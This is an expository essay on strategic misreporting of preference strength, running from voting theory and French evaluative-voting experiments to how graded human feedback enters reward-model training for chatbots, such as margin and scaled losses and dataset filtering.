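In a large electorate, tolerating a very small gain from misreporting can make a big difference. Suppose a million people give range-normalized scores to three options. The organiser adds a separate random number between 0 and 3,000 to each total, then picks the highest. One person can move each total by at most one point, which changes the result with a probability of at most 3 in 3,000. So nobody can gain more than 0.001 of the distance between their best and worst options by misreporting. If everyone is honest, the winner's original total is at most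 3,000 points below the highest original total. Everyone gives a 1 to some option, so that highest total is at least 333,333 and the loss is less than 1%.

A slight dislike of lying can now outweigh the incentive to exaggerate, but people who don't mind lying still have no reason to be honest. The guarantee also doesn't protect against a bloc of 1,000 people who exaggerate together.

Hylland's theorem also depends on letting utilities take any value and ruling out even small gains from lying. Dutta and colleagues show this with a rule for two people and three options, where everyone's utilities are multiples of some fixed step. If the two people have opposite rankings and both value the shared middle option at 0.5 or more, that option wins with a small probability. With the remaining probability, and in all other cases, they toss a coin between their favourites, or pick the favourite they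 share. With steps of 1/8, the middle option's chance can be as high as 1/9 without giving anyone a reason to lie. If utilities could take any value, someone whose second choice was worth more than 7/8 might gain by claiming that it was their favourite, but never by more than 1/18. Intensity can therefore have some influence if the organiser tolerates a gain of that size. If no gain is tolerated, the middle option's chance must fall towards zero as the steps get finer.

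### When raters know only what is likely

Kim (2013), in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, requires only that honesty be a rater's best strategy on average, given how likely other people's preferences are and assuming they report honestly. With two options, this weaker requirement doesn't increase the welfare a rule can achieve. A rater's average chance of getting their preferred option still can't depend on how strongly they prefer it, and Azrieli and Kim proved that no rule that meets this requirement beats the best rule based on rankings.

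Kim proves that an honest rule using intensity can beat every ordinal rule. The proof assumes at least three options and five raters, with each rater's preferences drawn independently from the same distribution, which treats all the options alike. His example has two raters and three options, with each rater's utility for their middle option spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each rater's favourite gets 1 point and their worst option gets 0. Their middle option gets 0.85 points if they value it above 0.71, and 0.35 otherwise. The option with the highest total wins.

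Giving the middle option the higher score makes it more likely to win, but takes some probability from the best option as well as from the worst. These effects cancel out for a voter who values the middle option at 0.71, so voters who value it more prefer to give it the higher score, and those who value it less prefer the lower one. The rule reaches an average total utility of 1.625, compared with 1.583 for the Borda count, the best ordinal rule here. A planner who knew everyone's exact utilities would reach 1.639, so this one extra piece of information provides three quarters of the possible improvement over the Borda count.

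The assumption that all options look alike in advance is essential. Suppose you rank the options A, B, C, with B almost as good as A, and you know the other rater probably ranks them C, B, A. Under the Borda count, an honest ballot leads to a three-way tie, while putting B first makes B win. Kim also cites Majumdar and Sen, who found that, in a setting without this symmetry, the only ranking-based rules that keep people honest are dictatorships.

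Large populations may make intensity reports less necessary. *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) assumes that how strongly people feel is unrelated to how they rank the options. A planner can then replace each person's unknown utility for, say, their second choice with the average utility of second choices, because the individual errors nearly cancel out in a large population. A suitable points system based on rankings will therefore very likely come close to the highest social welfare. With three options and a symmetric distribution of utilities, that system is the Borda count. With seven options and normally distributed utilities, the points from first to last place should be 1, 0.56, 0.26, 0, −0.26, −0.56 and −1.

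Pivato's assumption excludes the cases where intensity matters most. If one option's supporters care much more than its opponents, the errors all go in the same direction, and adding more people won't cancel them. He has a similar result for rules that elect an option preferred by a majority to each of the others. It requires that, for each pair of options, the average and the median of people's utility differences have the same sign. A lukewarm majority facing a passionate minority violates that condition.

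He also assumes that people vote honestly, and considers the strategic problem "essentially solved" because other researchers have designed games whose equilibria almost always produce the intended choice. However, these games are not strategyproof, because each player's best strategy depends on what the others do.

We also can't simply use Kim's theorem to fill the gap, because it assumes that preferences are independent draws that treat all options alike. In a large population, every option then has nearly the same average utility, so it hardly matters which one wins. Pivato raises this objection to a similar model. When one option is clearly better for the group, people are likely to have some idea of which options lead, and then Kim's guarantee of honesty no longer applies.

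## How voters and raters behave in practice

If voters in a large election are strategic, nearly all their ratings should be at the top or bottom of the scale. Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues (2014), in *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?*, tested rating ballots on real voters during the first round of the 2012 French presidential election. At five polling stations in Louvigny, Saint-Etienne and Strasbourg, people who had just cast their official vote could also fill in an approval ballot and a form for grading the ten candidates, knowing that neither would count. Of the 4,319 people who voted at these stations, 2,340 took part. The grading scale ran from −1 to 1 in Louvigny, from 0 to 2 in Saint-Etienne and from 0 to 20 in Strasbourg.

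### Middle grades and missing top grades

Only 2% to 6% of voters, depending on the city, gave one candidate the top grade and all the others the bottom grade. On the approval ballots, 25% approved just one candidate.

Voters in Strasbourg graded candidates from 0 to 20, a scale they knew well because French schools use it. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017) report in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* that 42% of the grades there were 0, 21% were 5, 10 or 15, and 3% were 20. A blank counted as 0, so we can't tell how many of the zeros were deliberate. The shortage of 20s is easier to interpret, because a strategic voter gives at least one candidate the maximum. If all the voters had done that, at least 10% of the grades would have been 20s, since there were ten candidates. Only 3% were, so at least seven ballots in ten had no 20, and most voters used less influence than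 they had.

*Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) describes a second experiment, held in Strasbourg and Hérouville-Saint-Clair during the 2017 presidential election. This time the researchers handed out different scales at random within each place. In Hérouville, 661 people graded 11 candidates from 0 to 3 or from 0 to 5.

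| Share of voters who | 0 to 3 | 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| gave only top and bottom grades | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| gave only top and bottom grades to the five major candidates | 18% | 8.7% |
| used the whole length of the scale | 83.5% | 65.0% |

The share of voters who used only the highest and lowest grades fell by more than half when the scale had six steps instead of four. Strategic voters would use only those grades on either scale, so many of the extreme ballots on the four-step scale were probably honest opinions rounded to the nearest available grade.

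Almost everyone gave somebody a 0. Of the 35% who didn't use all of the longer scale, most gave nobody a 5. A voter whose grades run from 0 to 3 has 60% of the influence she could have had on a contest between her favourite and her least favourite. Sylvain Spinelli, who heads a French association that campaigns for rating ballots, has compared this restraint to "abstaining just a bit".

The bottom grades also seem to reflect dislike more than tactics. Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen were both leading candidates in 2017, so a strategic voter who approved of neither would have given both a 0 on the scale from 0 to 3. But 40% of the people who didn't approve of Macron gave him a 1 or a 2, while only 7% of those who didn't approve of Le Pen gave her one of those grades.

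### What negative grades change

The French voters treated the scale −1, 0, 1 differently from 0, 1, 2. A strategic voter would treat them the same, because adding the same number to every grade doesn't change who wins. The next table shows how the five leading candidates of 2012 ranked under each rule, after Baujard and colleagues reweighted the ballots to match the national vote.

| Candidate | Official vote | Approval | 0 to 2 | 0 to 20 | −1 to 1 |
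|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| François Hollande | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nicolas Sarkozy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Marine Le Pen | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| François Bayrou | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Hollande won on every scale. Le Pen came eighth on the scale with a negative grade, behind three candidates who had each received less than 3% of the official vote. This was partly because a blank counted as 0, which was the middle grade on that scale but the bottom grade on the others, so little-known candidates gained when voters left them blank.

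In 2017, minor candidates did better when the scale included a negative grade, even though a blank counted as the lowest grade on every scale. When the three grades were −1, 0 and 1 instead of 0, 1 and 2, the average for Jacques Cheminade, a little-known candidate, rose from 0.14 to 0.37 points above the minimum. Le Pen's average barely changed, from 0.15 to 0.18. Many people were apparently willing to give an unknown candidate the lowest grade if it was zero, but not if it was negative.

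The negative grade changed who came first in one comparison. Among the roughly 250 people in Strasbourg who used each three-step scale, Mélenchon beat Benoît Hamon by 1.22 to 1.09 without a negative grade, and Hamon beat Mélenchon by 1.28 to 1.21 with one, again measured from the minimum. This is weak evidence that labels can decide an election, because the volunteers weren't representative of French voters, the lead was small both times, and Mélenchon came first on the four-step scales with or without a negative grade. But the gains of the minor candidates are hard to explain if everyone was voting strategically.

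### When the result matters to the rater

None of these ballots affected who became president, so the voters had nothing to gain by exaggerating. Some of the same people were less candid in the official vote. In Strasbourg in 2012, 8.8% of those who disclosed their official vote had voted for someone other than the candidate they graded highest, and half of them had voted for Hollande, the frontrunner. Another 13.1% had chosen one of several candidates who shared their highest grade, some perhaps for tactical reasons. In their paper on the 2017 experiment, Baujard and colleagues add that if France adopted rating ballots, parties and the media would probably explain the tactics, and more voters would use them.

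In an exit poll during the 2004 US presidential election, about 26% of people who rated the candidates used only the two ends of the scale. *Range voting "Encourages honesty"?*, a page on a website that campaigns for range voting, concludes that at least 74% of range voters are honest or partly honest. It contrasts them with the 90% or so of Ralph Nader's supporters who voted for somebody else in 2000. But the people in the exit poll were answering a survey, not choosing a president as Nader's supporters were. The 74% is also a doubtful measure of honesty, because people can give middle ratings dishonestly and extreme ones sincerely.

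*Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting* (Igersheim, Baujard and colleagues, 2016) compared the 2012 field experiment with a laboratory experiment in which participants' earnings depended on which candidate won. The laboratory participants used the different scales in similar ways, as strategic voters would, but the voters at the polling stations did not. The researchers suggest that people may read a scale differently, especially its negative grades, when they are judging real politicians.

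*Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* (Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues, 2010) reports on laboratory elections in which each participant had a favourite position and liked others less the further they were from it. Rational strategy predicted individual votes very well under approval voting but poorly in two-round elections, where the calculations are harder and people fell back on simple rules of thumb. However, an approval ballot has no middle grades, so the experiment tested which candidates people would approve of and couldn't test whether they would abandon honest middle grades on a longer scale.

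### Simulated elections

Simulations can estimate how often exaggeration would work and how much worse off it would leave the group, but they can't show how people actually behave. Green-Armytage used surveys from 1968 to 2008 in which Americans rated politicians from 0 to 100. He treated the ratings as honest and set up imaginary elections between the politicians, including 931 with three candidates. For each election, he checked whether the people who preferred some losing candidate to the winner could make that candidate win by misreporting together, if everyone else stayed honest. The table gives the percentage of elections in which they could.

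| Rule | Three candidates | Six candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Range voting | 58.7% | 92.8% |
| Approval voting | 57.8% | 88.2% |
| Borda count | 55.3% | 92.1% |
| Plurality voting | 28.9% | 69.6% |
| Hare's rule | 3.1% | 22.1% |

Under Hare's rule, also called instant-runoff voting, voters rank the candidates, and the candidate with the fewest first places drops out in each round until one is left. Under range voting, the tactics are simple, and everyone in the group gives their candidate the maximum score and all the others the minimum.

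These figures measure opportunities for strategic voting. For the strategy to work, the members of the group, which might include half the electorate, would all have to settle on the same candidate while the winner's supporters did nothing in response. Green-Armytage notes that estimating how often people would take these opportunities requires further assumptions.

Smith instead measured the damage to social welfare. He simulated elections with 5 to 200 voters and two to five candidates, using six ways of generating the voters' utilities. He then calculated how far the winner's total utility fell short of the best candidate's. The next table covers elections with 20 voters and four candidates, in which every utility was an independent random number. It gives each shortfall as a percentage of the shortfall from picking a winner at random.

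| Rule | All voters honest | All voters strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Range voting | 5% | 21% |
| Approval voting | 13% | 21% |
| Borda count | 11% | 49% |
| Hare's rule | 21% | 56% |
| Plurality voting | 28% | 56% |

When voters exaggerate, the welfare they lose under range voting is about four times as large. Range voting then does no better than approval voting, because Smith's strategic voters fill in both kinds of ballot the same way. Both rules still do better than the other three when voters are strategic. Smith reports that no rule beat range voting in any of the 144 combinations of settings, whether the voters were honest or strategic.

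In the second column, Smith's strategic voters all believe that the same two candidates are ahead, and the program picks those two regardless of how much voters like them. Under plurality voting, everyone then votes for one of the two, which amounts to a majority vote between two random candidates. Smith simulated that procedure separately and found the same 56% shortfall. Real frontrunners usually have a lot of support, so strategic voting would probably do less harm in a real election than in these simulations, particularly under rules that leave the other candidates no chance.

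The comparison also depends on how many people would vote strategically under each rule. Range voting with only strategic voters has the same 21% shortfall as Hare's rule with only honest voters. If people are more honest under Hare's rule because tactical voting seldom works under it, much of range voting's advantage disappears.

Both authors have taken sides on which rule to use. Smith argues for range voting in a paper hosted on the campaign website mentioned above. Green-Armytage has proposed rules that combine Hare's rule with pairwise majority voting. Baujard and colleagues, who study rating ballots without campaigning for them, advise against adopting them before further tests.

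### What an extreme rating can mean

A rater who gives four chatbot answers 100, 100, 0 and 0 may be exaggerating to help the first two, but the same ratings could have other causes. She may use the ends of every scale she is given, a habit that survey researchers call an extreme response style. She may think that two answers are excellent and two are useless, and be indifferent within each pair. Or she may not have read the answers.

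An organiser could tell these raters apart by varying the incentive to exaggerate. A strategic rater should change her middle scores when told that different options are in the lead, and should have no reason to exaggerate when her ratings no longer affect anything. Someone with an extreme response style would keep using the ends of the scale. A careless rater would give different scores if she saw the same answers again. The French field experiments varied the scale but not the incentive, so they can't separate strategy from style in this way.

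Data from AI training contain examples of unreliable ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for annotators who had rated the same or very similar content more than once. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the harmfulness of two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot conversations, the typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on 56% of pairs of similar items. The figure was 37% in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are.

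The researchers then classified 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had rated identical content at least 15 points apart. They judged that the annotator had no real opinion in 57% of the cases and had formed one on the spot in 32%. They had to infer what annotators were thinking, but strategy seems unlikely to explain why someone would give a routine greeting both 10 and 100.

Inconsistent ratings can also push an average in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half did. If the two halves rated equally many prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, half of the 13.19-point shift given in Ghafouri and colleagues' summary. A 6.6-point shift would still matter to a developer who has to set a cutoff for harmful content.

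The gap doesn't prove that the consistent half is closer to the truth. Someone who rates every prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent and has the highest possible average. Anyone who deliberately exaggerated every time would pass the same test. If 10 of 100 annotators did this and a developer removed the 50 least consistent, the exaggerators' share would rise from 10% to 20%.

Ghafouri and colleagues provide direct evidence of careless and unsettled answers in AI feedback, but their tests could not detect strategic exaggeration. The case for expecting exaggeration rests on what raters stand to gain from it.

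### Which AI raters have a motive

A rater's incentives depend partly on what the developer wants from the ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes, or have some authority over how the system behaves, as representatives of the wider population.

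Paid annotators who follow a company's guidelines usually have the first role. Designers can compare their answers with model answers and overrule any they disagree with. Annotators risk losing the work if they exaggerate, and they may never use the product. The comparison does give them a reason to guess what the designers want to hear, but not to overstate their own preferences.

When annotators' ratings serve as evidence, their motives depend on the question. Few people care which of two answers about the boiling point of a liquid wins, and a developer can look up the correct one. A committed partisan judging whether a chatbot's answer about an election is biased may care a great deal. A developer who wants to learn what the community thinks can't treat disagreement as a sign of error, because a divided community should produce divided ratings.

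Raters with authority have the clearest motive to exaggerate. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give developers a reason to act even if the developers disagree. A developer could suitably ask these raters whether the system should be able to produce a given output, and from that question they would learn how the developer will use their answers. The developer could also ask them, as representatives of the community, how to weigh helpfulness against harmfulness. A rater who thinks avoiding harm is slightly more important could reply that nothing else matters, and no answer key would reveal the exaggeration.

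A rater's influence depends on how many people rate the same thing. If three people rate an answer from 0 to 100 and the developer takes the average, one of them can move the average by up to 33 points. The same person has little effect on a reward model trained on many thousands of other people's ratings. Chatbot users have a stake in how the chatbot behaves, but each is normally one of very many, so they would have to coordinate to have much influence.

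Organisations that a developer consults about values are better placed to gain from exaggerating. They care about the outcome, they may know how the developer will combine the reports, and there may be only a few of them. Suppose ten groups each have a reward function on a similar scale, and the developer adds up what they submit without rescaling. A group that multiplied its numbers by nine would have as much weight as the other nine together.

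## How stated strength enters reward model training

Most developers ignore how strong raters say a preference is, so raters can't gain by overstating it. According to Nathan Lambert's 2025 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common practice is to reduce raters' graded answers to a chosen response and a rejected one. But strength is useful information, and several training methods keep it.

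### Why developers ask how much better

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose a response that mentions the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for each of 80 users and raises it by 10 units for each of the other 20. Mentioning the grant adds 120 units to total utility, but 80% of comparisons go against it. If users instead rated responses by their true utilities, a model fitted to the ratings by least squares would learn the average utility of each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of these averages from comparisons alone, however many there are.

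Strength also matters when only one person's preferences count. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that uses only comparisons of responses can always select the model its developer would like best. For example, suppose two models differ on only two prompts. The first model gives the better response to a medical question, and the second gives the better response to a request for a story. Two developers might agree on which response to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the medical question and the other cares more about the story. Both would produce the same comparisons, so a method that uses nothing else has to select the same model for both, and that model is the wrong one for one of them.

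Training involves such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples during a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Average performance improved, but on 27% of the examples it ended lower than it started.

To measure preference strength, the researchers hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, and collected more than 25,000 judgements of pairs of responses. For each pair, a labeler picked the better response and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. The value was 6.34 for a pair in which the worse response was an error message, and 0.13 for a pair in which both responses were accurate but one was more formal and informative. The researchers then trained one model on these amounts and another on the comparisons alone. On held-out judgements, the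 model trained on the amounts predicted them with about 56% less squared error.

This shows that the amounts follow a pattern a model can learn. Consistent exaggeration would also produce a pattern, so the test can't show that the amounts are honest. Another of their experiments comes closer to showing that. Labelers chose which of two models they preferred overall, when the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the labeler's stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on comparisons.

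Labelers didn't have to pay the amounts they wrote. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which real and hypothetical payments gave broadly similar answers, but a labeler who wanted to sway the model could still have written a large amount for free. The researchers also used variance normalization, dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, so a labeler who multiplied every amount by ten would have gained nothing. They justify this on the grounds that multiplying a reward function by a constant doesn't change which model it favours. That is true of a single reward function, but dividing five people's amounts by five different constants changes how much each person counts. This matters less in their setting, because they want to learn only the developer's preference and say explicitly that they are not combining different people's preferences, but it would matter to a developer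 who does want to combine them.

### Four ways to use a stated strength

Developers can use regression to fit a reward model to ratings of single responses. If several people rate the same response, the model minimizes squared error by giving it their average rating. Regression is therefore an additive rule, and Ruth could again make answer A win by changing her 7 to a 10.

Other methods start from comparisons with a grade, such as "slightly better" or "much better". Ordinary training assigns each comparison a loss of −log σ(d), where d is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one, and adjusts the rewards to minimize the total loss. The grade can enter this loss in three places.

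| Method | Loss for one comparison | Weakest and strongest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled loss | −m × log σ(d) | m = 1 and m = 3 |
| Margin loss | −log σ(d − m) | m = 0 and m = 3 |
| Soft labels | −p × log σ(d) − (1 − p) × log σ(−d) | p = 0.65 and p = 0.95 |

Under the scaled loss, one "much better" rating counts as much as three "slightly better" ratings. The margin loss subtracts a margin m from the chosen response's lead in reward, so training pushes the two rewards further apart. Soft labels turn the grade into a probability that the chosen response is better.

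*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, introduced the margin loss. Annotators chose between four grades, from "negligibly better" to "significantly better". Margins made the reward model more accurate on pairs where one response was clearly better, and larger margins helped more. They also tended to split the rewards into a high group and a low group. According to Lambert's textbook, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it brought diminishing improvements after scaling up.

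Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), who built a dataset of graded comparisons at the chip maker NVIDIA, introduced the scaled loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. On a standard test of reward models, the scaled loss reached 92.7% accuracy, while the margin loss and ordinary training both reached 91.5%. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Beyond Binary Preferences* with the same data and smaller models. The margin loss was more accurate than the scaled loss with one base model (80% to 76%) and less accurate with another (75% to 80%). *Beyond Binary Preferences* calls all three methods in the table ad hoc because none is based on an account of how people choose a grade, and developers have to pick the numbers by hand.

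### Sixty raters against forty

Suppose 60 raters prefer response A and 40 prefer response B. Under ordinary training, the fitted gap d between the rewards of A and B minimises

−60 × log σ(d) − 40 × log σ(−d).

The two sides balance when 60 × σ(−d) = 40 × σ(d), which gives a gap of d = log(60/40) = +0.41, so A wins. If the 40 claim triple strength under the scaled loss, they count as 120 people, the gap becomes log(60/120) = −0.69, and B wins. If the 60 then also claim triple strength, the gap returns to log(180/120) = +0.41.

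The next table repeats the example for all four methods. For regression, the weakest grade is a stated gap of 1 and the strongest is a gap of 3. A positive number means A wins. The methods use different scales, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Who gives the strongest grade | Regression | Scaled loss | Margin loss | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | +0.20 | +0.41 | +0.41 | +0.12 |
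| Only the 40 | −0.60 | −0.69 | −0.48 | −0.36 |
| Everybody | +0.60 | +0.41 | +2.32 | +0.36 |

With regression, the scaled loss or soft labels, a minority that exaggerates this way can win if it makes up more than a quarter of the raters and the majority stays with the weakest grade. The margin loss is somewhat harder to exploit. When the two rewards are equal, a rater without a margin pulls the gap towards their side with a force of σ(0) = 0.5, and a rater with a margin of 3 pulls with σ(3) = 0.95. No margin can raise the force above 1, so a minority can at most double its pull and needs more than a third of the raters to win.

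When everybody exaggerates, only the margin loss widens A's existing lead, raising the gap from 0.41 to 2.32. The size of the gap matters because developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving away from its starting point. According to the 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a chatbot trained with this penalty produces each response with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ sets the strength of the penalty. If A and B were equally likely at first, τ is 1, and we ignore all other responses, the chatbot chooses A 60% of the time with a gap of 0.41 and 91% of the time with a gap of 2.32. The 40 therefore lose most of their remaining influence when both sides exaggerate.

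In the scaled loss, everyone's claims cancel out on this one question but not across questions. A reward model can't fit every comparison perfectly, and it will now fit this one more closely and questions where people gave milder grades less closely.

Suppose instead that the 40, rather than exaggerating, really do care three times as much as the 60. They would give the same grades, and the fitted gap would again be −0.69, which is now the right answer for the group. Whitfill and Slocum's argument about the two developers applies here too. Because the data are identical in both cases, no loss function can make B win in one and A in the other. To tell the cases apart, a developer needs evidence beyond the grades, such as what people give up to get the response they prefer.

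### How datasets filter the grades

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger successor to the 2024 dataset, with 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators. Annotators grade each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and can't call a tie. The reward models are trained on these data with the scaled loss.

Three to five people grade each pair. The researchers keep the three grades that agree most, drop the pair if those three differ by more than two points, and otherwise average them and round to a whole number. They then leave pairs that rounded to zero out of the reward model's training data. Filtering and averaging the grades limits what a single exaggerator can do but doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. If two annotators grade a pair 1 and the third changes an honest 1 to a 3, the average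 rises to 1.67 and rounds to 2, which doubles the weight of the comparison.

The filter also removes most disagreement. If only three people grade a pair and one disagrees with the other two about which response is better, the filter drops the pair, because either their grades differ by more than two points or the average rounds to zero. Suppose the developer asks many questions like ours and draws three of the 100 raters at random for each. All three prefer A in 21.6% of cases and all three prefer B in 6.4%, so the filter drops the other 72%. The fitted gap among the remaining pairs is log(21.6/6.4) = +1.22, three times what it would be without the filter. If the 40 raters who prefer B now claim triple strength, the gap falls only to +0.12 and A still wins.

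With five raters per pair, exaggeration works again. At least three of the five always agree, and the filter discards the others. A has the majority in 68% of cases and B in 32%, but triple weight raises B's total to 95 against A's 68, and B wins with a gap of −0.33. So the protection in the first case came from discarding nearly three quarters of the data, including most of the minority's ratings. That may be reasonable if disagreement means that somebody made a mistake. The 2025 researchers say that a large disagreement suggests an overly subjective task or an annotator who missed something important. But a developer who wants to represent a divided public needs the pairs on which raters disagree.

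Groups of annotators can also grade differently without acting strategically. In the 2025 data, one contractor supplied annotators for general, science and coding questions, and another for questions in languages other than English. The first contractor's annotators most often chose grades near −2 and 2, while the second's averages clustered around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first contractor may have trained its annotators, openly or not, to give stronger judgements, though the second group's prompts may also have been easier. Whatever the cause, the scaled loss gives more weight to a comparison from the group that grades more strongly.

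### Letting the data set the scale

Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning the range of reward gaps that each grade covers. "Slightly better" might cover gaps from 0.2 to 1, and "better" gaps from 1 to 2. Their method fits the cut-offs between grades together with the rewards. To imitate poor calibration, they tested it on grades shifted by one step. Even when they shifted every grade, the reward model did about as well on a benchmark as one trained on the original grades.

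General grade inflation is fairly harmless under this method, because the cut-offs move with it. But everyone shares the same cut-offs, so if only the supporters of B inflate their grades, the model cannot learn that "much better" means less when they write it. A developer could fit separate cut-offs for each person, but that would need many grades from each of them and would erase real differences in how much people care.

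*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) compares stated preference strengths only within one annotator's answers. It trains the reward model to put a larger reward gap between two responses when an annotator called the preference "clear" than when the same annotator called it "slight". An annotator who calls every preference clear gains no extra influence, because their answers can't be ranked by strength. An annotator can still exaggerate selectively by saving "clear" for the questions they most want to influence.

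In a dataset with 227 annotators, these strength grades improved accuracy on a benchmark by only 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Ranking comparisons by how many annotators agreed improved accuracy by 3.0 points. Agreement is harder for one person to fake, but it measures how widely people share a preference. A comparison that divides annotators 60 to 40 ranks low on agreement even if the majority's choice would badly hurt the other 40 percent.

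### One graded answer per person

Graded answers can also show how preferences vary within a population. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) describe each voter by a vector of weights on the features of a response, with every voter's vector scaled to the same length. In an ordinary comparison, voters say which of two responses they prefer, while in a graded comparison they say whether they prefer one to the other by more than some threshold τ.

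Ge and colleagues show that one ordinary comparison from each voter is enough to find the response with the highest social welfare, if different voters answer different questions. This is consistent with the impossibility result of Siththaranjan and colleagues, who allow any utilities. Ge and colleagues assume that the features capture all preferences, that the developer can ask about every combination of features, and that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall. The last assumption removes most of the disagreement about intensity.

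A developer can't tell from one comparison per voter how unequally a response would benefit people. If half the voters have opposite weights to the other half, every comparison splits evenly, whichever issue divides them, so the developer can't find a response that avoids the issue. Ge and colleagues prove that one graded answer per voter is enough to recover the whole distribution of voters' weights, for almost any threshold.

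Their proof assumes honest answers. If a developer used graded answers to estimate the average voter, people who claimed a strong preference whenever they had any preference at all would pull that average harder than honest people. With d features, it follows from the model that their pull would be larger by a factor of

(1 − τ²)^(−(d − 1)/2).

For a threshold of 0.5, this is 1.33 with three features and about 18 with 21 features. Preferences above the threshold are rare when there are many features, so people who always claim them stand out more. Two ordinary comparisons per voter also identify the whole distribution. This takes answers from more people than the simpler estimates do, but no one has to report how strong a preference is.

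### Strength inferred from consistency

A developer can infer strength without asking about it by fitting a separate reward function to each rater. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who chooses A over B with probability p has a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)). The gap is about 1 for a rater who chooses A 73% of the time and about 2.9 for one who chooses it 95% of the time. When the developer adds up everyone's rewards, the second rater counts almost three times as much on this question as the first.

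Raters can exploit this even without a rating scale. Someone who would honestly pick A in 73 of 100 similar comparisons can triple their influence by picking it in 95. If they always pick A, the best-fitting reward gap has no upper limit, so the developer has to set one.

Consistency is a poor measure of preference strength, even among honest people. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would choose a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, though the stakes are very different. The 2026 survey describes models that give each annotator a consistency parameter β, so the chance of preferring y to y′ is σ(β × [r(y) − r(y′)]). Only the product of β and the reward gap affects the choices. If each person has their own reward function, their choices can't show whether a large product comes from strong feelings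 or careful reading.

Annotators rarely see the same comparison twice. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this makes strength hard to infer from choices in large datasets. A reward model has to estimate p from answers to similar questions, so much of a preference's apparent strength depends on which questions the model treats as similar.

### Misreporting without strength

When developers pool everyone's comparisons and ignore stated strength, raters can't gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they prefer a response. If there are only two responses, a rater who wants A to win has no better option than choosing A. With three or more, raters again have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

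Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary training on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, which here is the average probability that a response wins against each of the others. The proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to come up and that the model can assign any reward to any response. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* makes the more general point that loss functions act as implicit rules for combining preferences. The developer has therefore chosen a voting rule, perhaps without realising it, and that rule is open to the tactics that Daunou saw at the French Institute.

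In the earlier example with 21 electors, eight of them made B win by moving A below C. Suppose 21 annotators with the same preferences compare every pair of responses. The eight can get the same result by answering one of their three questions falsely and saying that C, which everybody thinks is the worst, beats A. A then wins 26 comparisons instead of 34, and the reward model ranks B, which wins 29, above A.

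Removing strength from the data also gives some protection. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count usually gives extreme utilities less weight than an average does. This hurts the students who need the Pell Grant, but it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme views. The researchers warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

Burying A in this way requires more knowledge than inflating a grade. The eight have to know that A is B's main rival and have the chance to compare A with C. An annotator who sees a few pairs from a large collection of prompts is unlikely to know which responses are in contention, but can choose "much better" on any graded form.

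## Combining rescaled reward functions from groups that may misreport

Suppose several hospitals in one city want a chatbot suited to their work, but training a separate model for each would cost too much. Each hospital submits a reward function that scores every possible response, and a developer trains one model on the sum. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) study arrangements like this in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*. Each hospital has a clear motive to exaggerate because it will use the model and is one of only a few groups whose rewards count. It can also misstate its reward for any response.

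The developer rescales every group's rewards, so a hospital gains nothing by multiplying all its rewards by nine. Training also includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. This penalty is a weight λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

### How a report moves the model

Let π₀(y) be the starting probability of response y, and let R(y) be the sum of all the groups' rescaled rewards for it. If the model can produce any mix of responses, the one that maximises expected total reward minus the KL penalty is

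π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

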